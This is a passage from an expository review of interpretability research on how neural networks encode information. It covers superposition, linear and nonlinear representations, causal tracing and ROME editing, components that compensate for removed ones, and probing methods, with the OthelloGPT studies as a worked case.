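The fitted formula also placed each word in the vectors of the tokens after it, so the edits covered more than one token. When the team edited only the target token's vectors, swapping one word for another worked almost as well, but moving a word to a new role worked much less often. In GPT-OSS, a word's identity is therefore fairly localised to its token, while sentence structure is spread over several tokens.

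A network that learned an unrelated vector for each word in each role, such as "cats as subject" and "cats as object", would need 500,000 vectors to cover 10,000 words and 50 roles. Learning words and roles separately would take 10,050. To test whether networks encode each pair independently, McCoy and colleagues withheld some pairs, such as C in third position, when fitting the formula, then tested it on sequences containing those pairs. If the pairs were encoded independently, the formula could do no better than chance at placing the leftover letters. With three unseen pairs there are $3! = 6$ arrangements, so chance accuracy would be one in six. Average accuracy was well above this kind of baseline for nearly all the small networks when several pairs were new, and for the language models' encodings of lists and sentences.

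The researchers supply the roles, so these results do not identify which roles a network uses. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that a formula with richer roles than the network's can still succeed because the extra detail can go unused. They claim only that the resulting vectors have the form of tensor products, not that networks compute tensor products. The vectors also fit that form only approximately. Zhang and McCoy fitted subject, verb and object roles to the vector at the full stop of sentences like "the actor will see the chef", and the fit explained between 64% and 74% of the variance in three language models. It is unclear what makes up the rest, although it evidently matters little for the narrow tasks in these tests.

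One probing result may be consistent with role structure, although it seems to count against it. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts*, trained linear probes on three language models to tell whether a named person, such as the doctor in a sentence about a doctor and a nurse, was doing the action or receiving it. Using the vector at the end of the sentence, the probes were right 97.5% to 98.9% of the time on word pairs seen in training. But probes trained on doctor/nurse and teacher/student scored only 28.3% on driver/passenger, where chance is 50%.

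With tensor products, there is no reason to expect such a probe to transfer. Swapping the doctor and the nurse changes the encoding by

$$(f_{\text{doctor}} - f_{\text{nurse}}) \otimes (r_{\text{agent}} - r_{\text{patient}}),$$

where the agent does the action and the patient receives it. The direction of this change depends on the two words. A probe can therefore read the roles of a doctor and a nurse perfectly without having found a general direction for "agent". This would explain a score near chance but not one well below it, which Dawlah and colleagues attribute to the way they set up the probe. At the person's own token, transfer was slightly better than chance, at 59% to 64%.

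### More features than dimensions

When a layer has more features to carry than dimensions, their directions have to overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* calls this arrangement *superposition*.

For example, a plane can hold three features as unit vectors at 120 degrees to one another. The dot product of any two is $\cos 120° = -0.5$. Each active feature adds its vector to the activation vector, and the network reads a feature by measuring the activation vector along that feature's direction.

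| Active features | Readings | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Two | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the ReLU removes all the interference and the network recovers the feature exactly. When two are active, it recovers the right features at half strength. When three are active, their vectors cancel, so the output is the same as when no feature is active.

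Whether the overlapping code is better than dropping a feature depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each feature is active independently with probability $p$, and measure error as the sum of squared errors. The overlapping code has an error of 0.5 when two features are active and 3 when all three are, so its average error is $1.5p^2 + 1.5p^3$. Giving two features a dimension each and guessing the third has an average error of $p(1-p)$. At $p = 0.01$, the overlapping code has about one sixty-fifth of that error. The two methods have equal error at $p = 1/3$, and dropping a feature is better when features are more common than that.

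"Toy Models of Superposition" found the same trade-off in networks that learned their own directions. The features were artificial, so they were known in advance, and each small network was trained to compress $n$ of them into fewer than $n$ hidden neurons and reconstruct them as $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}Wx + b)$. As Bau summarises the results, networks without the ReLU kept the most important features at right angles and discarded the rest. Networks with the ReLU did the same when most features were active most of the time, and used superposition only when features were rare.

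The paper also measures how much of a dimension each feature gets,

$$d_i = \frac{\lVert w_i\rVert^4}{\sum_j (w_i \cdot w_j)^2},$$

where $w_i$ is the vector for feature $i$. Each of the three vectors in the plane gets $1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3$, so the three features share the two dimensions equally. In the trained networks these fractions settled on a few discrete values, such as 1/2 when two features share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions. A probe for one feature in such a network will pick up interference from others, and recovering the overlapping directions without knowing them in advance is the job of dictionary learning methods such as sparse autoencoders.

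Features can also appear not to be at right angles because the researcher measured the angles in an unsuitable way. Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch treat a concept as a change, such as male to female, in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2023). They argue that concepts that can vary independently should be at right angles, and to get this result they replace the ordinary dot product with one that corrects for correlations among the model's output vectors. Bau suspects gaps in some of the proofs. The correction can't remove all superposition, because no dot product can make three vectors in a plane mutually perpendicular.

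### Overlap is different from combination

People also call representations "distributed" when independent properties combine, which is different from overlap. *Distributed Representations: Composition & Superposition* (Olah, 2023) distinguishes the two using an example of coloured shapes, with four colours, four shapes, and neurons that are each either on or off.

- With one neuron per coloured shape, the network needs 16 neurons and has one on at a time.
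- With one neuron per colour and one per shape, it needs 8 and has two on at a time. This is *composition*.
- With a binary number for each coloured shape, it needs only 4. Olah regards this as superposition at its maximum.

These codes make different things easy, so they aren't just more and more distributed versions of one idea. The 8-neuron code keeps colour separate from shape, so a layer that has learned to respond to red circles and red squares can respond to a red triangle without further training. The 4-neuron code can represent more unrelated objects, but a linear probe can't in general read colour or shape from it. The 16-neuron code poses a different problem for probing, because a probe for red works perfectly by adding up the four neurons for red shapes, yet Olah thinks it would be wrong to say that this code has a "red" feature.

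Composition and superposition also trade off, because both use the same set of activation patterns. Ten on/off neurons have $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ patterns, and ten on/off properties that combine freely use all of them, leaving no room for an eleventh. If only one thing is present at a time, the same neurons can distinguish 1,024 things, though reading them out takes a nonlinear step. Most real features are probably somewhere in between. They combine, but each is absent most of the time, so many combinations never occur and other features can use the patterns left over.

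### Does every feature have a direction?

So far, every feature in superposition still has a direction, even if it overlaps with others. The *linear representation hypothesis* generalises this to neural networks as a whole. Its weak form is that networks encode many features as directions, and its strong form is that they encode all features this way. Zhang and McCoy write one version as $h = \sum_i c_i$, where the activation vector $h$ is the sum of one vector $c_i$ for each concept present. Probing for a particular feature requires only the weak form, as long as that feature is among those encoded as directions. A catalogue of directions meant to contain everything a network represents requires the strong form.

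The way some language models represent days of the week is a problem for the strong form. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Joshua Engels and colleagues searched the activations of GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for features that need more than one dimension. They excluded two-dimensional encodings that only pair two independent features or mix features that never occur together. The remaining encodings included circles with the seven days or the twelve months arranged in order.

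They then tested whether models use the circles by asking questions such as which day is two days after Monday. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of the 49 questions about days and 125 of the 144 about months, while Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 and 143. When the researchers edited the activations to move the starting day or month to another point on the circle, the models' answers shifted to match.

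A linear probe would not have revealed the days' circular arrangement. If the seven days are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1 and each is measured along Monday's direction, Monday scores 1, Tuesday and Sunday 0.62, Wednesday and Saturday −0.22, and Thursday and Friday −0.90. A threshold of 0.8 picks out Monday without error, and seven such probes identify all seven days. Each probe uses a real direction, but the list of seven directions doesn't show that adding two days is a rotation of about 103 degrees, the same for every starting day.

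Many researchers are willing to rescue the hypothesis by letting a feature occupy a plane instead of a line, but this doesn't help with a second counterexample. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained gated recurrent networks to repeat a list of random tokens. The smallest networks they examined, with 48 and 64 hidden units, represented a given token with the same direction wherever it appeared in the list, but with a different magnitude for each position.

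A single number can encode two letters. If A is +1 and B is −1, adding half the second letter's value to the first letter's value gives 1.5 for AA, 0.5 for AB, −0.5 for BA and −1.5 for BB. The sign gives the first letter. After subtracting that letter's value, the sign of the remainder gives the second. Csordás and colleagues call such codes "onions", because one has to peel off the outer layer to reach the next. The second letter has no direction of its own. From the highest number to the lowest, it is A, B, A, B, so a linear probe, which can split the number line at only one point, gets at most three of the four right.

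The team tested this idea in the real networks by replacing tokens using edits that learned one scaling factor per position. These edits worked in the small networks, while edits that assumed a separate subspace for each position failed. Larger networks had linear encodings. The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis is therefore false as a claim about all networks, but nobody has shown that large language models use onion representations, and the small networks may have learned them because they had too little space for linear ones.

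Zhang and McCoy's recurrent networks show how an onion code could mislead a probing study. They trained gated recurrent networks with 256 hidden units to reverse sequences of six tokens. Linear probes read the last token, which the network outputs first, with 100% accuracy. Accuracy fell steadily for tokens output later, to 58.7% for the first token. This fall does not show that the network had partly lost the first token, because it reversed every test sequence correctly, and a filler-role formula could replace its hidden state with 99.96% success. An onion code would produce this fall in accuracy, although Zhang and McCoy did not test for one directly.

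An onion is a limiting case of tensor product binding. In the example above, the role vectors are just the single numbers 1 and 0.5. Each is a multiple of the other, so no unbinding vector exists and only the step-by-step method works.

Work from 2025 and 2026 has added more shapes. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) reviews studies that report circles for emotions, helices for numbers and curved surfaces for dates and years. In one case, a small transformer that had learned multiplication had a cluster of activations for each digit, and a linear direction could pick out each cluster. The ten clusters formed a pentagonal prism, with even digits at one end, odd digits at the other, and the digits at each end arranged by their remainder after division by 5. The ten apparently separate directions were therefore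 combinations of parity and remainder.

Lee and colleagues found something similar in their own experiment on OthelloGPT, a transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Earlier researchers had found a linear direction for each of the 64 squares in each of three states (empty, the current player's or the opponent's), 192 in all. Lee and colleagues trained a probe that builds all of these directions from one vector per square and one per state. It matched the 99% accuracy of the separate linear probes with 58% of their parameters. Compressing the 192 directions to the same size with a standard method that doesn't assume this structure gave only 85% accuracy.

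The square vectors also reflected the layout of the board, even though the model was trained only on lists of moves. For a typical square, about 60% of the nearest vectors belonged to squares that touch it. Some of this pattern came from the probe and the statistics of the game, since a weaker version appeared when the team replaced the model's activations with random codes for the same boards. Row and column distances explained 54% of the variance in similarity between square vectors for the real model, and 24% for the random codes. Lee and colleagues show that the 192 directions can be factored into squares and colours, but they do not claim that OthelloGPT itself keeps the two apart, and they leave open whether it uses the factors.

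## Whether information sits in one place in a network

A transformer produces many activation vectors. GPT-J, a language model with 28 layers, produces 280 of them in its residual stream for a ten-token prompt. Each layer also contains attention heads and an *MLP*, a small two-layer network that processes each token separately. Even if every feature had a clear direction within an activation vector, information about the prompt could be in any of these parts, or in several at once.

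Asking where a network holds a learned fact can mean asking which weights store it, which activations carry it, or which weights a researcher should change to alter it. A model that completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle" must store that fact in its weights, because only the weights persist between prompts. During a run, activations carry the fact from the weights to the output.

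### Tracing a fact through the activations

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced *causal tracing*, which uses three runs of a model to find the activations that matter when it recalls a fact.

1. Run the model on the prompt and save every activation.
2. Add random noise to the vectors for the subject, "The Space Needle", before the first layer. The model no longer receives a clear name, so the probability of "Seattle" falls.
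3. Repeat the noisy run, but at one token and one layer overwrite the activation with the saved one. Let the remaining layers compute as usual, and measure how much of the lost probability returns.

Repeating the third step for every token and layer gives a map of which activations can bring the answer back. Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one activation vector, at layer 15 on the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs there recovered only 1.6. (Activations at the end of the prompt in the last layers also had large effects, but the model produces its answer from those.)

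Meng and colleagues also restored activation vectors while keeping the MLP outputs at that token at their noisy values. Vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while vectors from higher layers kept most of theirs. Early vectors seem to matter because they are input to the middle MLPs. Meng and colleagues proposed that those MLPs retrieve facts about the subject, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

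They tested this by editing weights. Their method, *ROME* (Rank-One Model Editing), treats the second weight matrix $W$ of an MLP as a lookup table, in which one vector, the *key*, retrieves another, the *value*. To move the Space Needle to Paris, take the key $k$ that the MLP computes for "Space Needle", find a value $v$ that makes the model answer "Paris", and replace $W$ with

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^{T}}{(C^{-1}k)^{T}k}.$$

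Multiplying by $k$ gives $\hat{W}k = Wk + (v - Wk) = v$, so the table now returns the new value for this key. The matrix $C$ summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and including it limits damage to other entries. On 10,000 test questions, the edited model gave the target answer 99.8% of the time, compared with 22.2% before. Fine-tuning a single layer reached 99.6%, but in a harder test with false facts, only ROME both carried the change over to reworded prompts and left other subjects unchanged.

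### A successful edit is weak evidence of location

Tracing and editing results together seemed to show where a model stores its facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether the two methods agree for individual facts. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly and measured the tracing effect of the MLPs around each of nine layers. Separately, they used ROME to insert a false answer at each of those layers. They scored an edit by how much it raised the false answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise. For example, an edit that raises it from 0.02 to 0.90 scores $0.88/0.98 \approx 0.90$.

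If editing works best where the model stores a fact, tracing effects and edit scores should rise together. At layer 6, which ROME edits by default in GPT-J, their correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The tracing effect alone explained 1.6% of the variance in edit scores. The choice of layer explained 94.7%, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

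These percentages are a weaker test of causal tracing than they first appear. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, so most of the variance probably comes from failures at the last layer, which leaves little for tracing to predict. The result does undermine the use of editing to confirm a location, because an edit that works at almost every layer would also have worked at the wrong one.

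Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. This left more to explain, but tracing effects still added at most 3.2 percentage points. The relationship was clearest when they trained the model to give the right answer despite a noisy subject, which closely resembles the tracing setup.

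Tracing can correctly locate where a network stores a fact and still not predict which layers can be edited to change its answer. Suppose a toy network has ten layers and answers with the city that has the highest score in the residual stream. Only the MLP at layer 3 stores anything about the Space Needle, and it adds 5 to Seattle's score when it detects the name. Restoring MLP outputs one at a time correctly identifies layer 3. If we then edit layer 8 to add 10 to Paris's score when it detects the name, the network answers "Paris", although layer 8 never stored the original fact and layer 3 still does.

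In this network, restoring the whole stream instead of one MLP's output brings "Seattle" back at any layer. Before layer 3, it gives layer 3 a clean name as its input. After layer 3, it brings back the 5 points that layer 3 added. A large effect from restoring the stream therefore shows that the needed information passes through that point, but the storage could be earlier or later.

Hase and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for their results, that an edit at one layer overrides what other layers contribute. They summarise it as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well. Both studies used short English prompts and models that are small by current standards, so the details may not apply to newer models.

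In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) later found the same problem with a broader trait, truthfulness, in Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads. Following an earlier method, they trained a probe on each head, picked the 16 heads whose probes best separated true answers from false ones, and added a "truthful" vector to the outputs of those heads. The model's answers became more truthful, and the same procedure at 16 random heads had much less effect. But the vectors came from the same activations as the probes, so heads with poor probes may simply have received poor vectors.

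They therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. With these edits, random sets often did as well as the chosen heads, and both came close to fine-tuning with no restriction on heads. They also edited 24 random heads one at a time, and five matched the fine-tuned model, although probes on those five heads were not accurate. If that sample is representative, editing any one of about 200 heads in the model would match it too.

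Each single-head edit was applied through one head, but the size of the change depended on the outputs of all 32 heads in that layer, so an edit limited to one head's own output might have done worse. The argument against a unique location still holds, because this was true of the edits at every head. A successful edit shows that later layers respond to the change, but it gives little evidence about whether the model had been using that location for the same purpose.

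### Components that compensate

Removing a component seems to be a better test because it measures what the network loses, but later components may respond to the removal. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family as it recalled facts. They measured each layer's direct contribution to the score of the model's top answer, then replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured how far the score fell.

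For most layers and prompts, the fall was smaller than the direct contribution, though one would expect it to be at least as large because later layers may also depend on the missing output. In one example, disabling attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to contribute substantially more. This compensation is usually partial. It wasn't caused by *dropout*, a training technique that disables random parts of a network, because this model was trained without it.

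Suppose a component adds 10 to the right answer's score, but removing it lowers the score by only 6. Two quite different networks would give this result, so it doesn't establish that the network has a spare copy of the information.

| Network | Main component | Later component | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a backup, intact | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| With a backup, main component removed | 0 | 4 | 4 |
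| With a counterweight, intact | 10 | −4 | 6 |
| With a counterweight, main component removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The backup starts working only when the main component fails, while the counterweight always subtracts 40% of whatever the main component adds. Disabling the main component therefore raises the later component's contribution by 4 in both networks, because the backup starts adding 4 and the counterweight stops subtracting 4. Only the network with the backup has another source for the answer. McGrath and colleagues also saw signs of counterweights in late MLPs, which pushed down the top answer and did so less after an attention layer was disabled.

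Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that counterweights explain self-repair in general. They asked four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried between 52.7% and 56.6% of the effect on the verdict. Instead of just deleting these core neurons, they adjusted the true/false signal in them by degrees. A setting of $\lambda = 1$ leaves the signal as it is, 0 removes it and −1 reverses it. The contribution of a later unit $r$ to the right verdict then roughly followed a straight line,

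$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda.$$

For example, a unit with $\text{own}_r = 1$ and $\gamma_r = -3$ contributes −2 in the intact model, 1 when the core signal is gone and 4 when the signal is reversed. The unit responds to the core in the same proportion throughout, so nothing switches on. The contribution of a backup that activated only after a failure would instead stay flat and then rise. Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines to three settings and used them to predict contributions at the settings halfway between, with an out-of-sample $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model.

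Of the 81 later units that the core could affect, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Their sizes varied a lot. As the core signal weakened and then reversed, the score of one counterweight in Llama went from −0.10 to 0.25 *nats*, and one in Qwen went from −5.7 to 8.7. A difference of 1 nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. (These ranges include settings far beyond full reversal, where the straight-line fit no longer holds.) A positive value at $\lambda = 0$ means that the unit gets some information about the verdict from elsewhere, so a counterweight can also be a partial backup.

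Ahmad and colleagues present this as a single explanation for a phenomenon that Rushing and Nanda had called noisy and unlikely to have one. That claim goes further than Ahmad and colleagues' evidence, which comes mainly from one task and from units selected because their weights favour words for true or false. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), researchers removed ten information-retrieving heads one by one from a small model, Pythia-410M, and saw both kinds of response. Heads that suppress copied words did so less and less, until they had almost stopped, while the net contribution of backup heads grew.

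Removing components one at a time can also miss the backups themselves. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested this on GPT-2 small, where earlier research had identified three main heads that copy a name into the answer and eight backups for them. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one from the intact model barely distinguished the backups from other heads, with an AUC of 0.60. (The AUC is the chance that a random backup ranks above a random other head, so guessing would give 0.5.) Ranking heads by how much their importance grew after the main heads were removed raised the AUC to 0.94.

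### Many copies or one spread-out code

If removing any one unit from a layer changes almost nothing, but removing the whole layer significantly worsens the network's performance, the layer may contain many copies of the same detector, or it may spread each thing it detects over many units. We can compare three arrangements of 100 units. In all three, the detectors are independent and equally important, and each writes in its own direction.

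| Arrangement | Output variance lost by removing one unit | Output variance kept by the best single direction | Best unit's correlation with a detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 copies of one detector | 0.01% | 100% | 1 |
| 100 detectors, one per unit | 1% | 1% | 1 |
| 100 detectors, each spread equally over all units | 1% | 1% | 0.1 |

Removing one unit loses at most 1% in every case, and real units differ so much in importance that a small loss doesn't reveal the arrangement. Keeping only the best direction of the layer's output identifies the copies, because they all respond together, but it can't distinguish one detector per unit from detectors spread over every unit. Telling those two apart requires checking whether a single unit tracks each detector. That check is also needed when one direction is enough, because the thousand noisy colour neurons from earlier could all write along a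 single direction even though none is a good copy of the colour.

*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026) reports both measurements for transformers built to be easier to interpret. Many of their MLP units compute something close to a logical AND by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1. Such a unit gives 0.81 for inputs of 0.9 and 0.9, but only 0.09 for inputs of 0.9 and 0.1. Removing one AND unit typically left the model's loss almost unchanged. Removing every AND unit in the model raised the loss by 0.65 nats, which roughly halves the probability of the correct next token.

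To find out which arrangement was responsible, Oskin removed one layer's AND units and added back a version of their combined output that kept only $r$ directions, a *rank-$r$ reconstruction*. If $L$ is the loss of the intact model, $L_0$ the loss with the units removed and $L_r$ the loss with the reconstruction added, the share restored is

$$\frac{L_0 - L_r}{L_0 - L}.$$

In the first layer, 4 directions restored 95% of the effect. By Oskin's measure of redundancy, this layer had 183 units for each distinct operation, and a single unit could reproduce an operation with a correlation above 0.9, so the layer does contain many near-copies. The number of directions needed rose with depth to about 256 near the end of the 12-layer model, while redundancy fell to 14 units per operation. Each operation there drew on 15 to 40 units, and the best single unit reached a correlation of only 0.4 to 0.7.

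High activity was a poor indicator of a unit's importance. In every layer, one pattern accounted for 74% to 90% of the variance in the AND units' activations, and a single unit could reproduce it. But in one late layer, adding back a single direction restored only 3.7% of the loss. Ranking units by how much their activations vary would therefore have emphasised a pattern that contributes little to the model's performance.

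Even in that late layer, some information was localised to a single unit. One unit detected newlines with an AUC of 1.00, and another detected digits with 0.97, at least as well as the best linear combination of all the AND units. Operations spread over many units tended to be more abstract. One responded to clause and sentence boundaries and involved 21 units, none of which could reproduce it alone.

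Oskin then added a training penalty for units whose activations are correlated. This reduced the number of units that had to be edited to shift a concept from a median of 562, which were active together, to one. The model predicted text about as well with or without the penalty, so we cannot tell from its performance which arrangement it has. Oskin also describes the penalty as spreading concepts more widely, which suggests that the single unit is a convenient place to edit but not necessarily the concept's only location.

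No one yet knows whether ordinary transformers have the same pattern. Oskin considers it plausible, and the test would work on them unchanged, but the paper reports results only for the purpose-built model. That model has the usual residual stream and matches a conventional model in quality, but its units multiply two bounded values, and extra training penalties push those values towards 0 or 1. All the models have 125 million parameters, and Oskin trained each configuration only once.

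After "The cat is much bigger", about 1,200 components contributed to an ordinary model's prediction of "than". In the purpose-built model of the same size, about 31 contributed before the correlation penalty and 15 after it. This is only one prediction, and counting components doesn't show whether each holds a copy of the information or only part of it. Still, the difference gives reason to doubt that the purpose-built model shows how concentrated information is in ordinary models.

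## What a probe reads and what it adds

A probe is itself a trained model, so its accuracy depends on the researcher's choices as well as on the network. For example, a researcher who wants to know whether a language model distinguishes nouns from other words would follow four steps.

1. Label examples of the property, here by marking each word in a set of sentences as a noun or not.
2. Run the model on the sentences, leaving its weights alone, and save the activation vector for each word at some layer.
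3. Fit the probe to most of the saved vectors, so that it gives the correct labels as high a probability as possible.
4. Measure its accuracy on the remaining vectors.

For a property with $C$ possible values, a linear probe computes

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(Wx + b),$$

where $x$ is the activation vector with its $d$ numbers, $W$ is a $C \times d$ matrix of weights and $b$ is a list of $C$ constants. Each row of $W$ is a direction that yields a score for one value of the property, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If there are only two values, the probe amounts to a threshold on the vector's position along a single direction. Nonlinear probes usually have one hidden layer, as in $\mathrm{softmax}(W_1\mathrm{ReLU}(W_2x))$.

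A probe can learn the wrong feature if its training examples are poorly chosen. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a researcher looking for a "politician" feature. If all the examples are names of people, some of them politicians, the probe may pick up a feature for anything political, which would also respond to "The Democratic Party". If the examples are politicians' names and random words, it may pick up a feature for people in general. Testing on held-out examples from the same set reveals neither mistake, though testing on new kinds of input might, which matters to anyone using a probe as a monitor.

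### A property that the network never computes

Network A had one neuron for colour, $c$, and one for shape, $s$, each +1 or −1. No linear probe can read a third property, whether the two values match, from these two neurons. The scores $w_1c + w_2s + b$ for the two matching inputs, (+1, +1) and (−1, −1), average to $b$, and so do the scores for the two mismatching inputs. The probe therefore can't put the matching inputs on one side of a threshold and the mismatching inputs on the other, so it gets at most three of the four right.

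A nonlinear probe needs only two hidden neurons, because

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(c+s) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-c-s) = |c+s|,$$

which is 2 when the values match and 0 when they don't. This probe is right every time, even if A's next layer reads only the colour and ignores the shape. The network holds the ingredients, and the probe does the computing.

Restricting the probe to linear functions fixes this example but not the general problem. Suppose the layer has a third neuron, $r = \mathrm{ReLU}(c+s)$, which a later layer uses to detect when both values are +1. Then $2r - c - s - 1$ equals 1 for both matching inputs and −1 for both mismatching ones. A linear probe can now read the match perfectly, even though the network may never use it. A wide layer contains many neurons that respond to combinations of properties, and a linear probe can combine their outputs to compute other properties.

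### Control tasks and simpler probes

A probe could also learn which words are nouns by memorising a label for each word, without using anything the model encodes about grammar. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) uses a *control task*, a check that John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed in 2019. Each word type gets a random label, drawn in the same proportions as the real labels, and keeps it wherever the word occurs. The researcher then fits a second probe of the same kind to these labels. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. If a probe scored 95% on nouns and 93% on random labels, its selectivity would be 2 percentage points, and its success on nouns would be weak evidence that the model encodes anything beyond word identity.

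Selectivity depends as much on the probe and the dataset as on the network. Network A has four types of input, so there are 16 ways to assign two labels to them. A linear probe can fit 14 of these perfectly and scores 75% on the other two, so its average control accuracy is 96.9%. Its selectivity for colour is therefore only 3.1 points, even though colour has its own neuron. A large enough nonlinear probe can fit all 16, so its selectivity is zero for both colour and the match. Low selectivity doesn't show that information is missing. Control tasks are useful only when there are more input types than the probe can memorise.

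Simpler probes can memorise less. Gurnee and colleagues restrict linear probes further, to at most $k$ neurons, which also locates a feature more precisely. With $k = 1$, a probe would read colour perfectly in network A but not in network B. Gurnee and colleagues applied such probes to over 100 features in seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Some neurons in the middle layers seemed dedicated to a single context, such as Python code. In early layers, many features were spread over small groups of neurons that each also responded to unrelated things.

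Limiting a probe's complexity can't correct bad labels, and a simple probe may still read a property that merely correlates with the intended one. The limit can also make an encoding harder to find. In the onion codes of small recurrent networks, a letter could have no direction of its own even though the network used it. The best-known probing dispute involved a similar failure, but the labels caused it.

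### Whose disc is it?

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board, one playing black and the other white. Any line of the opponent's discs caught between the new disc and another of the player's own changes colour. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer, OthelloGPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received each game as a list of squares and learned to predict the next one, without being given the board or the rules. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. It had not just memorised games, because a model trained on games that excluded one of the four possible openings still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

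Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error rate of at least 20.4%, not much better than the 26.7% on an untrained copy of the model. Nonlinear probes had an error rate as low as 1.7% on the trained model, but no lower than 25.4% on the untrained copy. The researchers concluded that the model's representation of the board appeared "to be nonlinear in an essential way".

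*Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* (Nanda) suggested labelling each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. The model predicts moves for both players, so it might represent the discs this way. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) tested both sets of labels on the same model.

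| Probe | Labels | Accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

The first probe failed for the same reason a linear probe can't read whether colour and shape match. Let $u$ be +1 if a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let $t$ be +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. The disc is black when $u$ and $t$ match, so its colour is the product $ut$, which a nonlinear probe can compute itself.

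The size of the failure also fits this account. About 53% of squares in Li and colleagues' data were empty, so a probe that always recognised empty squares and guessed the colour of each disc at random would be right about 76.5% of the time. That is close to the accuracy of the linear black/white probes in both studies.

Even with the original labels, a researcher could have avoided the problem by fitting one linear probe to black's turns and another to white's. "Black" means "mine" on black's turns and "the opponent's" on white's, so each probe would have had a single direction to find. Whether the encoding of "black" looks linear therefore depends on which positions the researcher pools as well as on the labels.

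Both studies also edited the model's internal representation of the board. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations step by step until their nonlinear probe read a chosen disc as the other colour, then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors fell from 2.68 to 0.12 with the intervention. Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" or "yours" direction at each layer and averaged 0.10 errors. They could also erase a disc by adding the "empty" direction, with an average of 0.02 errors.

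These interventions show that the model uses board information, but the first two don't show which vocabulary is right. At any given turn, changing a disc from black to white is the same as changing its owner, so an edit designed in either vocabulary should give the same legal moves. (Interventions have a wider version of this problem when researchers let a nonlinear function do the translating.)

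There are still good reasons to prefer "mine" and "yours" to colour labels. A transformer layer begins by multiplying its input by a matrix, so later layers can use ownership directly but would have to compute colour. This is true whichever labels a researcher chooses, although the choice affects how the encoding looks from outside. Ownership also suits the rules, which are the same for both players when discs are labelled this way. Nanda and colleagues found attention heads that attend only to moves by one player, alternating between odd and even positions as the turn changes.

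A single vocabulary may also be incomplete. A linear probe could also read which discs had just changed colour, and subtracting that direction for a disc reduced errors from 1.686 to 0.486. "Empty" meant something close to "not played". Its direction was nearly opposite to the vector that first-layer attention heads write when someone plays on a square, with an average cosine similarity of −0.862 (−1 would be exactly opposite). "Empty" therefore resembles the default value in the sparse array.

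Nanda and colleagues describe a hypothetical network that computes gravity and has a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents distance nonlinearly, but it linearly represents squared distance, which is the quantity in Newton's law. A researcher who looks only for distance may conclude that the network uses a complicated encoding.

The Othello result has held in other trained models. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe with the new labels worked on a separately trained model, and even on one with a single layer. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) trained seven kinds of language model, including Llama 2 and Mistral, and used a method that needs no examples pairing moves with boards. In some cases, all seven identified board positions with up to 99% accuracy.

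### When word associations are enough

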